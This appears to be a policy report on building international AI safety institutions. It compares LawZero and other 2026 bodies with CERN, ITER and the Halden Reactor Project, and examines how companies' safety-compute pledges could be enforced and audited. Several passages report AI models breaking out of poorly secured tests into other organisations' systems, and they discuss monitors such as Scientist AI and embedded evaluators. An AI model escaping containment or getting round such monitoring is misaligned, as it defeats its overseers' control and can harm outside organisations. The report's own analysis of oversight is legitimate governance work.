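LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is the nearest thing to a joint safety laboratory. Bengio launched it in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By August it had raised more than $35 million, with a grant from the Gates Foundation, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (about US$215 million), as LawZero (2026) announced. It also has a grant from the Alignment Project.

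Two governments now fund LawZero but don't own it, so it isn't a joint laboratory like CERN. It is also far smaller. The new money would cover three or four days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. LawZero plans to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*) and will also have to buy compute for them.

LawZero avoids the problem of model access by building its own system, called Scientist AI. Most companies are developing agents that pursue goals, whereas Scientist AI is supposed only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training data include the source of each claim, so the system would learn that a certain website claims a miracle diet works, rather than that the diet works. One planned use is to check other companies' agents by estimating the probability that an agent's next action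 will cause harm, and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that such a predictor can be safe, and announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The argument is that a system trained to give honest probabilities can predict what agents will do, and what will follow, without choosing its answers to influence what happens. A summary on Yoshua Bengio's website describes the ideal the system is trained to approximate. How closely a real system of useful size can approximate that ideal is a separate question, and a good reason to fund the experiment. Even if Scientist AI works, it won't show why an existing commercial model misbehaves.

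The September money also pays for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership, according to Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. CIFAR, the research organisation that handled Canada's contribution of up to $1 million to the Alignment Project, told applicants that this money was likewise reserved for Canadian research. Such conditions make contributions easier to win because governments like to see their money spent at home, but they can also stop a joint body from choosing the best people and sites.

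#### Assessment bodies

Two international groups review the evidence. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated them. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly voted to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of existing research on civilian AI. The summary is meant to be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies, a formula that Ho and colleagues had suggested borrowing from the IPCC. Neither group runs a laboratory or gives grants, so they can do little more than point out where the research is poor.

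| Body | Form | Resources | Output by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Network | Nine countries and the EU, with their own institutes | Guidance on how to evaluate models |
| Alignment Project | Grant fund | £27 million | 60 grants |
| LawZero | Closest to a joint laboratory | Up to C$300 million in new public money | A mathematical safety argument for Scientist AI |
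| International AI Safety Report | Assessment body | More than 100 experts | Reviews of the evidence on AI risks and safeguards |
| UN scientific panel | Assessment body | 40 experts | Has the task of writing a yearly summary |

### The calls of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI could soon take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control, and that no company or country would dare to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

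The statement doesn't name an institution. Governance tools for slowing down many companies at once would eventually need a standards body with some enforcement power. The technical tools require research, because a government that agrees to limit the pace of development has to be able to tell whether others are doing the same. This research is close to the verification work that the Venice funds would have paid for, so a grant fund or laboratory could reasonably take on the technical half of the request. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, also wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

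The September steps between the United States and China were more modest. While Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, as Amodei noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline lets two governments warn each other but needs no research staff or shared budget, so it isn't any of the five forms. Still, if an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and attacks a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation could prevent a much worse misunderstanding. Amodei wants the United States to go further by coordinating with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

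In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for a standards body in an open letter. The letter followed several incidents in which AI models broke out of badly secured tests and into other organisations' systems. The body would set rules for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. Advanced models would start out isolated from outside networks and under independent oversight. A month earlier, six companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, but it had no formal means of enforcement. The scientists considered voluntary commitments insufficient.

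Opposition came from two directions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign, and has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not an existential threat. Even if he is right, containment rules are a normal response to engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI, an objection that is stronger within Europe than outside it.

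A registry of incidents would give researchers useful data, as accident reports do in aviation. But the October letter does not propose a laboratory or grants, so the money to study the data would have to come from elsewhere.

Five European governments plan a joint AI centre for defence rather than safety research. In November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden announced that they intended to join France's International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). The centre will share good practice and help armed forces adopt AI faster, and it is open only to "like-minded nations". The members still have to draft its founding texts, but they plan to have it fully working in 2027.

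## How CERN, ITER and the Halden Reactor Project have worked

The five governments behind the defence centre want it fully working in 2027. International laboratories usually take much longer. CERN took almost five years to go from a first proposal to a treaty in force, and ITER plans to start its research in 2034, 49 years after the idea was launched. Advocates of an international AI laboratory usually cite CERN and ITER. The Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear safety programme in Norway, is far less famous but a closer match, because it studied safety and its members included competing companies.

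### CERN

CERN studies the basic constituents of matter by accelerating particles and smashing them together. According to CERN's *Our History*, it was founded because European physicists had been leaving for America since the Second World War and because its founders hoped a shared laboratory would help unite the continent.

Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints an early appeal that the physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a conference in Lausanne in 1949. Twelve states signed CERN's convention in 1953, and it took effect on 29 September 1954. The director-general laid the foundation stone in mid-1955, and the first accelerator started up in 1957, about eight years after the appeal.

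CERN's members pay according to their national income. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the council resets the scale of contributions every three years, using each state's average income over the latest three years for which figures exist, and it can reduce poorer members' contributions. The 25 members owe 1.232 billion Swiss francs for 2026, according to CERN. Germany pays 252 million of that and Estonia 2 million, but each has one vote in the council. A state that joins late must also pay towards the equipment the others have already bought, so it gains less by waiting.

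The convention bars CERN from work "for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. But a member state can withhold any information it thinks would harm its security if shared, so Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, could join without revealing anything about them.

CERN's members gave up very little by publishing openly. The convention limits CERN to "pure scientific and fundamental" research, and nobody can sell a newly discovered particle or make a weapon out of it. Their valuable asset was the accelerator, which a rival couldn't copy by reading the papers. Frontier AI models are nearly the opposite case, because they are very expensive to train and cost almost nothing to copy.

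CERN has achieved what its founders wanted. Its physicists discovered the W, Z and Higgs bosons, and the World Wide Web began there as a by-product.

Governments still like their contributions to be spent on orders from their own industries, so CERN calculates each member state's return by dividing its share of supply contracts by its share of the budget. A country that pays 5% of the budget and wins 4% of the contracts has a return of 0.8, and CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* would class it as "poorly balanced". CERN places the contracts itself, whereas ITER's members chose a very different arrangement.

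### ITER

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER, under construction in southern France, should show whether a reactor can do this usefully. It is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* on 21 November 2006, and it took effect eleven months later.

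Europe, as host, pays 45.6% of ITER's construction costs, and the other six members pay 9.1% each. According to ITER, every member gets all the scientific results and intellectual property the project generates, whatever share it pays. ITER must also publish its scientific results, after a reasonable delay to allow time to protect inventions.

ITER's members supply about nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings instead of money. Each has set up a "domestic agency", with its own staff and budget, that orders the parts from industry. ITER says it works this way because every member wants companies that can later build fusion power plants. Having seven governments learn to make difficult components is inefficient if the only aim is to finish one reactor, but it helped persuade them to fund the project.

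#### Why shared manufacturing slowed construction

ITER's central organisation has to assemble parts ordered by the members' domestic agencies. Because those agencies hold the contracts, ITER can't simply take the work elsewhere if a manufacturer is late or makes a mistake. Moving a component from one member to another requires the consent of the members concerned, according to the text of the agreement in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Raising the total budget or changing how members share it requires a unanimous vote, so any of the seven members can block either change.

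A reactor also needs all its parts. Suppose each of the seven agencies has a 90% chance of delivering on time, and their delays are unrelated. The chance that all seven are on time is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel, is an example of the problem. Manufacturers in Europe and South Korea separately made its nine sectors, which have to fit together precisely. Some arrived late. The edges that engineers were supposed to weld together needed repairs, as did cooling pipes on the thermal shield, according to Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director-general. Nuclear Engineering International reports that ITER dropped its 2025 target for first plasma (a brief initial test with hot gas) because meeting it would have meant running a machine with known defects.

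| Milestone | Date in the 2016 schedule | Date in the 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma | December 2025, already moved from 2020 | No separate target |
| Start of research operations | Not a separate stage | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the intended fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

Presenting the new schedule, ITER's Becoulet blamed late deliveries, quality problems, difficulties with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans". This is management's own explanation, though admitting to unrealistic plans was frank. Shared manufacturing contributed directly to the late deliveries and quality problems, but not to the pandemic, and a project with a single manufacturer could also have promised too much.

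Costs have grown even faster than the timetable. In 2006 governments expected construction to cost €4.7 billion. Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, after a rise of €4.2 billion, and doubted whether the EU could finance it. The two figures use different price levels and cover different things, but inflation can't explain most of the increase. According to IFPiLM, a Polish fusion institute, the 2024 schedule added about €5 billion to the cost of the whole project.

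Construction has gone better recently. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), ITER installed the sixth of nine sector modules in July 2026, almost six months early, and expected to install the last about a year later. Europe delivered its final vessel sector in October. So the arrangement can work, but ITER hasn't yet produced fusion.

### The Halden Reactor Project

The Halden reactor sits inside a mountain in southern Norway and originally supplied steam to a paper mill. From 1958 it was also the centre of a joint research programme, which became the oldest joint project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) ran both the reactor and the programme.

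Reactor fuel usually consists of uranium pellets inside long metal tubes. Engineers need to know whether the tubes will crack after years of use and what happens to them if the cooling water escapes. They can find out directly by fitting these fuel rods with instruments, putting them in a reactor and sometimes testing them until they fail. A power company can't do that in a plant that supplies a city, and a test reactor is expensive for any one country to run.

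#### Who paid and who saw the results

*NRC Plans to Participate in the OECD Halden Reactor Project During 1997-1999* (Taylor, 1996) describes the project from the perspective of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The 1994 budget was $14.5 million. Norway paid 35.2%, Japan about 8%, and the other voting members roughly in proportion to national output. Some income also came from selling steam.

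This was very good value for most members. The NRC contributed $2.85 million to a three-year programme worth $40 million, so it got about $14 of research for every dollar it put in (NRC, 1999).

Each OECD country in the project had one voting member, usually a regulator or a national laboratory. Other organisations could join without a vote. *NRC Participation in the OECD Halden Reactor Project During 2012–2014* (Sheron, 2011) lists General Electric, Westinghouse and Mitsubishi's nuclear fuel business among the members, and these companies compete to sell fuel. They could attend the board's meetings but couldn't outvote the regulators who would later use the results to judge their products.

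Halden's members agreed a joint research programme every three years, and all of them received its data. A member could also pay for a private experiment under a separate contract and decide whether to show anyone the results. A fuel company could therefore share the cost of studying how fuel in general behaves in an accident, and still test a new design without helping its rivals.

#### What the data were for

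Regulators used Halden's data to check what companies told them. When the NRC had to defend its decision to license a fuel containing plutonium at the Catawba power station in 2005, its staff entered hundreds of Halden measurements as evidence. The NRC also relied partly on Halden's results when it approved the industry's plans for inspecting the inside of ageing reactors.

A long-running programme can also prepare for questions that its members aren't asking yet. In the early 1980s the NRC lost interest in fuel research and stopped following that side of the project. Halden kept testing fuel that had spent longer and longer in a reactor. By the mid-1990s American companies wanted to use their fuel for longer, and the NRC could update its safety calculations with data that already existed. An AI safety body whose funders chose a new topic every year would find this difficult.

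Halden also studied the people who run reactors, and this research took about 40% of its 1995 budget. Licensed operators dealt with staged accidents in a simulated control room. In one NRC study using Halden's software, operators made half as many errors with computerised procedures as with paper ones, although they started more quickly with paper.

#### Fabricated tests

In spring 2019 IFE's management received a warning about old experiments at the reactor. The investigation that followed found scientific misconduct in five projects for four customers between 1995 and 2003. According to IFE, staff had changed data or test set-ups against the customers' specifications and hidden it well. Bellona (2020), an environmental group that obtained the investigators' report, says staff did this when they couldn't meet the test requirements or the deadlines. Three of the four customers said the misconduct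 had no safety consequences, and the fourth neither confirmed nor denied it.

All five were private contracts. The investigators found nothing wrong in the joint programme, whose data went to dozens of organisations with the expertise to notice something odd. That scrutiny may well have discouraged cheating, though one investigation can't prove it. The case also shows that a respected non-profit can produce dishonest safety research. The Norwegian regulator found that IFE had a weak safety culture, and nobody exposed the fabrication for at least 16 years.

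#### The closure and its replacement

IFE's board closed the reactor permanently in June 2018 for technical and financial reasons. Many countries regarded it as a strategic asset, but IFE owned it, and their contributions gave them data and votes on the programme but no right to keep the reactor running. NEA's *Framework for Irradiation Experiments II (FIDES-II) Strategic Plan* (2023) acknowledges that the sudden loss exposed the danger of doing almost all such testing in one place.

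Some of the research continued. Scientists kept examining fuel from earlier experiments, partly at a Swedish laboratory, although problems transporting it delayed them. The control-room studies didn't need a reactor and became a separate project in 2021. IFE also compiled decades of results into a database, which the NEA now makes available to its member countries. The original project ends this month, according to the NEA's *Halden Reactor Project*.

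The replacement, FIDES, uses test reactors in several countries. According to NEA's *Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES‑II)*, the second version has eight experimental programmes for 2024–2027, and membership fees contribute €13 million to work worth about €30 million. The operators of the experiments and others with a special interest in them supply much of the rest.

Experts began planning the replacement in 2018, but it did not launch until 2021. One of its main programmes, which studies the behaviour of heavily used fuel in a sudden power surge, had completed its first test by July 2025, as ANS's *Joint NEA project performs high-burnup test* (2025) reported.

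FIDES also keeps its results private at first. The members who set up an experiment jointly own its results, and other members may use them for internal research. Under NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II*, the board decides how long to withhold results from outsiders. If the board sets no period, the results stay private until nine years after the agreement took effect, when any NEA member country can ask for them.

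| | CERN | ITER | Halden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did states join? | To keep physicists in Europe and bring its countries together | To test fusion power and teach their industries to build it | To get safety data much more cheaply than they could alone |
| How do they divide the cost? | By national income | Europe pays 45.6% and the others 9.1% each, mostly in parts | Norway paid about a third, and most others paid roughly by national output |
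| Who gets the results? | Everyone | Members, with scientific results published later | Members for the joint programme, and the sponsor for private tests |
| How long did it take to start? | About eight years from the first appeal to the first accelerator | 49 years, if research starts in 2034 | Little time, because Norway supplied the reactor |
| What has it delivered? | Major discoveries in physics, and the Web | A partly assembled reactor | Data that regulators use to license and inspect reactors |

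### Testing the comparison with AI

Gary Marcus, like Seger and colleagues, favours the CERN model because it pools resources and shares findings. Ho and colleagues also drew on it, but doubted that a joint laboratory could get the AI models it needed, or hire experts without weakening AI companies' own safety teams.

CERN's history gives supporters some evidence that shared equipment can attract researchers. Its founders believed that excellent facilities would stop scientists from leaving Europe, and physicists from around the world now work there. But those scientists had mainly been going to university and government laboratories, while an AI laboratory would compete with companies that can offer researchers both very high pay and the best models. The doubt about access to models is more serious, and CERN and ITER offer little guidance on it because they own their machines.

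#### Speed

If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's baseline, it grows about a thousandfold in five years, roughly the time CERN took to get from a proposal to a treaty in force. An AI laboratory that took as long would open with a plan for models that were no longer in use.

ITER's delays came mainly from design, negotiation and construction, which took decades, rather than from its treaty, which took effect within a year of signature. An AI safety laboratory could avoid the slowest part because it could rent processors and download an open model in its first week. It could also copy FIDES, which runs on a contract between organisations instead of a treaty and needed only two signatures to take effect.

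#### Commercial value

AI safety findings often have commercial value, unlike CERN's. Halden is the better guide because reliable fuel is also a commercial advantage, yet its members still found a large area of common research. AI companies could likewise fund research on detecting deception in models together, and pay separately for tests of their own products.

The nine-year default would be far too long for AI. A delay of a few weeks or months might protect a company's lead and still let others use the finding before it was out of date.

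Nuclear companies had a motive that most AI companies lack. They can't load a new fuel into a commercial reactor until a regulator accepts that it is safe, and Halden's data helped them make that case. If AI developers needed similar approval, they would have a strong reason to pay for trusted tests. Without that requirement, a company might still save money by sharing research, but it would lose much less by staying out.

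#### Secrecy

CERN can publish everything because its results are harmless. Halden and FIDES restrict access mainly to protect their funders' investment. AI safety research needs restrictions for security reasons as well as commercial ones.

An AI model is also much easier to steal than the nuclear fuel studied at Halden. A stolen fuel rod would be dangerously radioactive, and the thief would still need a factory to make more, whereas a copy of a model's weights is the complete product. Membership rules like Halden's could help decide who sees the findings, but an AI laboratory would need far stricter security for the models themselves.

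#### Equipment that somebody else owns

Halden's members depended on a reactor that one institute could close, much as outside AI researchers depend on a company that can withdraw its model. The obvious remedy is to spread the research across several owners, as FIDES did. Access to models from four companies would be more secure than access to models from one.

This helps less in AI than in nuclear research. Engineers can often move a fuel experiment to another suitable reactor, because they are studying the fuel. When AI researchers study a particular model, the model is both the equipment and the subject. They can keep the data from old experiments, as Halden's members did, but they can't run new experiments on a model its owner has shut down.

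#### Rivalry between states

All three organisations show that states can cooperate, within limits, despite serious disputes. CERN's council condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The NEA lists Russia's participation in Halden as suspended, but still lists the United States and China as participants. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia is still a full member of ITER despite the EU's sanctions.

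ITER would find it hard to remove a member, because its agreement has no procedure for expulsion and the reactor needs parts from every member. No member may give notice to leave in the first ten years, and the agreement never gives the host a right to leave. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs. FIDES members can withdraw with six months' notice. ITER's rules offer more protection against a change of government, which matters if a laboratory needs money for decades, but it would be much harder to persuade a cautious government to accept them.

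Rivals may find fusion research easier to share because its commercial and strategic rewards are still far away. AI already affects hacking, intelligence gathering and the economy, so the leading states have more to lose by helping each other. Even the ITER agreement doesn't require members to transfer equipment or technology against their own export controls. A joint AI laboratory with the same clause could admit China and still be unable to send its Chinese partners the American processors they needed for their experiments.

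## How a commitment can be made binding and checked

If a company pledges a fixed share of its resources to safety, someone must be able to enforce the pledge and check whether the company has kept it. Members of ITER, the international fusion project, could not give notice to leave in its first ten years. Nothing comparable bound OpenAI to its promise of compute for the Superalignment team, which never got the amount it expected.

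### Why a sincere promise fails

Suppose a laboratory promises 20 of its 100 units of compute to safety research, and breaking the promise would cost it $100 million in lost staff and reputation. In a quiet quarter, using those 20 units on its next model would earn only $50 million, so it keeps the promise. If a rival then releases a much better model, the same 20 units could win back $400 million of business. The laboratory would now come out $300 million ahead by breaking the promise, even if it made the promise sincerely. A deterrent that is large enough in an ordinary quarter can therefore be too small when competition is most intense, which is probably also when rushed capability research is most dangerous.

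The people behind a commitment may also leave. Both leaders of OpenAI's team left within a year of the announcement. Founders who stay may still lose control of the budget to investors or to managers whose job is to ship the next product.

The large early share that Gan favours would help with both problems, because the company would pay the most while the people who made the promise are still in charge.

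A company bound by a commitment may get stuck with a bad rule. Gan's tests suggest that this matters mainly when safety research also advances capability, so a binding commitment can be fairly rigid about the fraction that goes to safety research but needs some way to revise what counts as safety research.

### Who can enforce each kind of commitment

| Means | Who can enforce it | What undoes it |
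|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Usually nobody, though staff and journalists can embarrass the company | The company reinterprets it or drops it |
| Board resolution | The board, against its own managers | Another vote of the board |
| Charter | Stockholders, in court | A vote of the board and the stockholders |
| Irrevocable transfer of money or shares | The recipient, who already owns the asset | Very little, unless the company controls the recipient |
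| Contract between companies | The other companies that signed | All of them agree to end it, or to look away |
| Licence condition | The regulator, which can suspend the licence | The regulator rewrites the condition |
| Statute | Regulators and courts | The legislature repeals it, or the government stops enforcing it |

Some public promises now have a little legal force. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, the largest AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company could write the share of resources it commits to safety research into that framework. But it could later amend the framework if it published its reasons, and $1 million is trivial for a company like Anthropic.

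A charter here means the legal document that establishes a company, unlike the OpenAI Charter that contained the "merge and assist" clause, which was only a published statement of principles. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose. If such a company is listed, stockholders who together own $2 million of its shares can sue over that balance. Courts give directors a lot of room to decide what "balance" means, but a percentage written into the charter would leave much less open to interpretation.

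An irrevocable transfer is the strongest commitment a company can make without government involvement, because it can't back out once it has handed over the money. This works for cash and shares, but not for access to future models, which the company has to keep providing. The recipient also has to be independent of the company, unlike Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund.

Rival companies that sign a contract with each other may all find it expensive in the same year and quietly agree not to enforce it. A contract with an independent body, like BP's with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, is better because that body has no reason to release the company from its commitment.

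A licence condition can't bind AI developers who don't need a licence, but a statute could impose the duty directly, as Britain did with its gambling levy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes compute allocation requirements for American companies, which by Gan's account include a minimum share for "transparent safety research". In principle, the group likes the alternative of limiting each company's assessed level of risk, but it warns that risk assessment is subjective, which makes that rule more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Officials could also abuse a compute share requirement, but it leaves them less to interpret.

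Amodei also wants legislation. His November outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. It doesn't include a minimum for safety research.

### What competition law and consumer law allow

Seger and colleagues wanted the leading laboratories to agree on a percentage. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

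The antitrust cases closest to safety research involve carmakers accused of agreeing to limit their work on pollution controls. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to hold back these controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A shared minimum for safety research that leaves every company free to do more is much easier to defend. A shared cap on capability research is legally riskier, because it looks like rivals agreeing to limit output. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

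Joint research carries less antitrust risk. American courts must weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harms, and a venture that has notified the authorities pays only actual damages if it loses, instead of the usual triple damages. A shared safety fund or laboratory could probably use these rules. A statute that required the same share from every company would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

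Under consumer law, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices without proving intent, but it must show that a claim would mislead a reasonable customer and matter to the customer's decision. That is hard with a research pledge, because few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker allocates its processors, and a promise as vague as "compute we've secured to date" is open to dispute. A false figure about the past is easier to challenge than a broken plan, especially if a listed company has given it to investors.

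In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). So the agency thinks its existing powers cover AI safety, and it can compel companies to hand over evidence that researchers never see. But a subpoena isn't a finding that anyone broke the law, and neither the documents nor the testimony is known to concern a promise about research spending.

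### Counting the compute

Someone still has to measure the share spent on safety research. The most detailed method is Dean and Larsen's Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (November 2026), which they designed to limit capability research.

Checking a commitment starts with a log of every job that runs on the company's processors, including the hours, chip type and time. The company also records the owner, code and data for each research job, and the account and amount of text processed for a model that serves customers. If an AI agent launches a training job, the log links the two so that an auditor can trace automated work back to its origin.

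The company then sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, using the strict definition of capability research described earlier. Customer traffic can count as capability research if the company later trains on it. In Dean and Larsen's example, counting this traffic raises capability research's share of compute from 64% to 66%.

Some chips do more computation per hour than others, so the company converts processor hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose it gives safety research 5,000 hours on old chips and capability research 5,000 hours on new chips that are four times as fast. Safety gets half the hours but only 20% of the compute, or 5,000 of 25,000 units counted in old-chip hours. The company also estimates how much of its hardware is idle, including spares and new racks not yet in use.

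The company then publishes, perhaps every two weeks, the split, the conversion rates, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes around 30 projects that it doesn't class as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute actually goes to capability research, the chance that the sample includes some of it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% does, the chance falls to about 45%, though a new sample every two weeks would soon make up for that. The weakness is that readers have to recognise a disguised project from the company's own description.

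Dean and Larsen suggest putting these reports in the company's SB 53 framework at first, then moving them to a document that carries real liability, such as its financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers much more carefully once a false one could get them into trouble.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this into two tasks: checking that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed split, and checking that there is no compute the auditor can't see.

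Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with those incentives. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

The weak point is deciding which computing jobs count as safety research. An auditor can count chips and compare invoices with electricity bills, but that won't reveal why somebody ran a job. The same training run might be an experiment on deception or a step towards a better product, and the code could look identical. The people who know the difference work for the company, which gains whenever a doubtful job is counted as safety research. There are also far too many jobs for an auditor to read, so AI has to do much of the sorting, and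 staff may learn which descriptions it accepts, even if nobody lies. Dean and Larsen have the same worry about research that a company runs on somebody else's machines.

### From a limit on capability to a minimum for safety

A company that wants to evade a cap on capability research, or pretend to meet a minimum for safety research, will label some of its capability research as safety. Dean and Larsen's strict classification is useful against both.

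A minimum is easier to verify than a cap in one respect. A company can prove that it has done enough safety research by opening only the records of the projects it wants to count, whereas proving that it has respected a cap requires accounting for all its compute, because the forbidden research could be running on any of it. Undeclared compute still matters if the minimum is a percentage, though. A company that declares 100 units of compute and uses 15 for safety reports 15%, but if it uses another 50 undeclared units for other work, the true share is 10%.

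The size of the error is a bigger problem. In Dean and Larsen's example, research outside capability takes only 4% of all compute. If their 6% error means six percentage points, it is larger than that whole share. If it means 6% of the capability figure, it is 3.8 points, which is nearly the whole share. With an error this large, a verifier could tell whether capability research takes 64% or 20% of compute, but not whether safety research takes 4% or 6%.

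The category of "non-capabilities" research is also too broad. It covers everything the auditor doesn't classify as capability research, so it could include the same pointless test run many times. This is harmless if the rule only caps capability research, but a company could use such work to meet a required minimum of non-capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's word "transparent" suggests counting only research that the company shows to outsiders. They could then judge whether the work was real, and a company would be reluctant to publish a valuable capability advance just to meet its quota.

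### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor can't learn from compute logs that a safety team keeps asking for processors and not getting them, but someone in regular contact with the team might find out in a week. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models.

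Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model just before release isn't enough. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself.

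Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators station supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison makes the AI version look stronger than it is, because bank supervisors work for the state, have legal powers over the bank, and can't be removed by it.

On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*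 (2026).

METR published its first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which suggests that METR was not simply deferring to the company.

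Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the missing material, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company couldn't provide it because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

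#### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). None of these terms sets a budget for safety research.

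Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026), but it is not legally binding. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the agreement into regulation. Doing so would make a pledge to accept auditors far more valuable.

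#### Should companies design their own oversight?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No." METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant that close to a client would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. Gyges writes that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

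Anthropic replies that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need to play a larger part.

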